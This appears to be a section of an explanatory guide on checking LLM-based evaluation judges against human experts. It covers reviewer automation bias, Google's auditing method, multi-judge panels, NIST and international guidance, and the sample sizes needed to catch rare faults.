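People who see a judge's verdict before giving their own may accept it without checking, a tendency called automation bias. This makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge would agree with an expert on 85% of outputs if the two worked separately. If the expert sees the verdicts and accepts half of the judge's mistakes, measured agreement rises to 92.5%. Experts who defer to the judge will also confirm more false flags and miss more faults in the outputs it passed.

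*Build an expert judge* recommends having a language model draft the labels and reasons, which experts then check and correct. This is faster than starting from nothing, but it could encourage experts to accept the model's mistakes. That risk may be acceptable for tuning labels, since the unseen test can reveal a badly tuned judge. The shortcut is a poor choice for the unseen labels and the release labels, because they are meant to reveal mistakes that language models make, and nothing later in the process will catch the ones experts accept.

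Hiding the judge's verdicts from experts is easy when they label a random sample. It is harder when they review flagged outputs, because experts who receive only flags know what the judge decided. The developer can mix in some outputs that the judge passed, without saying which are which. These can come from the random sample of passed outputs that the experts have to read anyway.

Reading the judge's reason can also help an expert notice a real fault. Experts can get this benefit by recording their own verdict before they read the reason, then recording any change. To find out how much reviewers defer to the judge, the developer can show them the judge's verdicts for a random half of the outputs and hide the rest. If agreement is much higher when the verdicts are visible, another expert can check the outputs on which reviewers changed their minds, to see whether the judge had merely persuaded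 them or had pointed out something they had missed.

### Google's method for auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing a judge that Google outlined in October 2026. A team first has the judge grade the same outputs several times to check whether its scores change. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. The team then compares the judge's scores with those of human experts, using measures such as kappa. Finally, it uses several judges. Each can grade a single quality, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score, and at least two different models can grade the same output.

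Running the judge several times on the same input is cheap and worth doing, even when the developer has set the "temperature" to zero to turn off deliberate randomness. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* says that this setting makes a judge completely consistent, but outputs can still vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests. A consistent judge can still be biased, so comparing it with experts is the most important part of the method.

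Google also suggests that comparing several models can help a team notice when evaluation quality is deteriorating, without immediate human review. New disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but Kohli's nine-judge panel showed that continued agreement is only weak evidence that their verdicts are still sound. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose verdicts are highly correlated. This stops a panel from counting nearly the same opinion several times, but it can't expose a mistake that all the judges share, so people still have to read some of the outputs that every judge passes.

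### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance on automated evaluation is recent and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they can't meet every evaluation objective.

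*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document for independent evaluators, builds on this draft and puts more emphasis on people. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The document asks evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using automated evaluation as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they set out to measure.

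The document recommends keeping tuning data separate from the data behind the final results. It suggests a starting split of 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It also recommends saving the judge's logs and recording model versions and settings, which makes later changes in the judge easier to trace. For a new evaluation, it suggests a small trial with automated checks or human spot checks, and refers readers to Singapore's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* for more detail.

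The companies' practices are more specific about human checks:

| | Labels for checking the judge | Standard for the judge | Later human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome for Developers | 30–50, plus 15–20 unseen | Targets chosen by the developer | When the judge model or the product's features change |
| Kong and colleagues (Netflix) | About 900 at the start | No more than two standard deviations below the average rater | About 300 outputs a week |
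| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A representative sample of unspecified size | None specified | "Periodic" |

Because the international guidance sets no numbers, it can apply to many kinds of test, but an evaluator could follow it and still use a sample that is far too small. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faults about three times in four, and a sample without faults can't show whether the judge would catch one. When faults are this rare, evaluators need a separate set of known faults to test the judge and a larger random sample to estimate how often the system fails.
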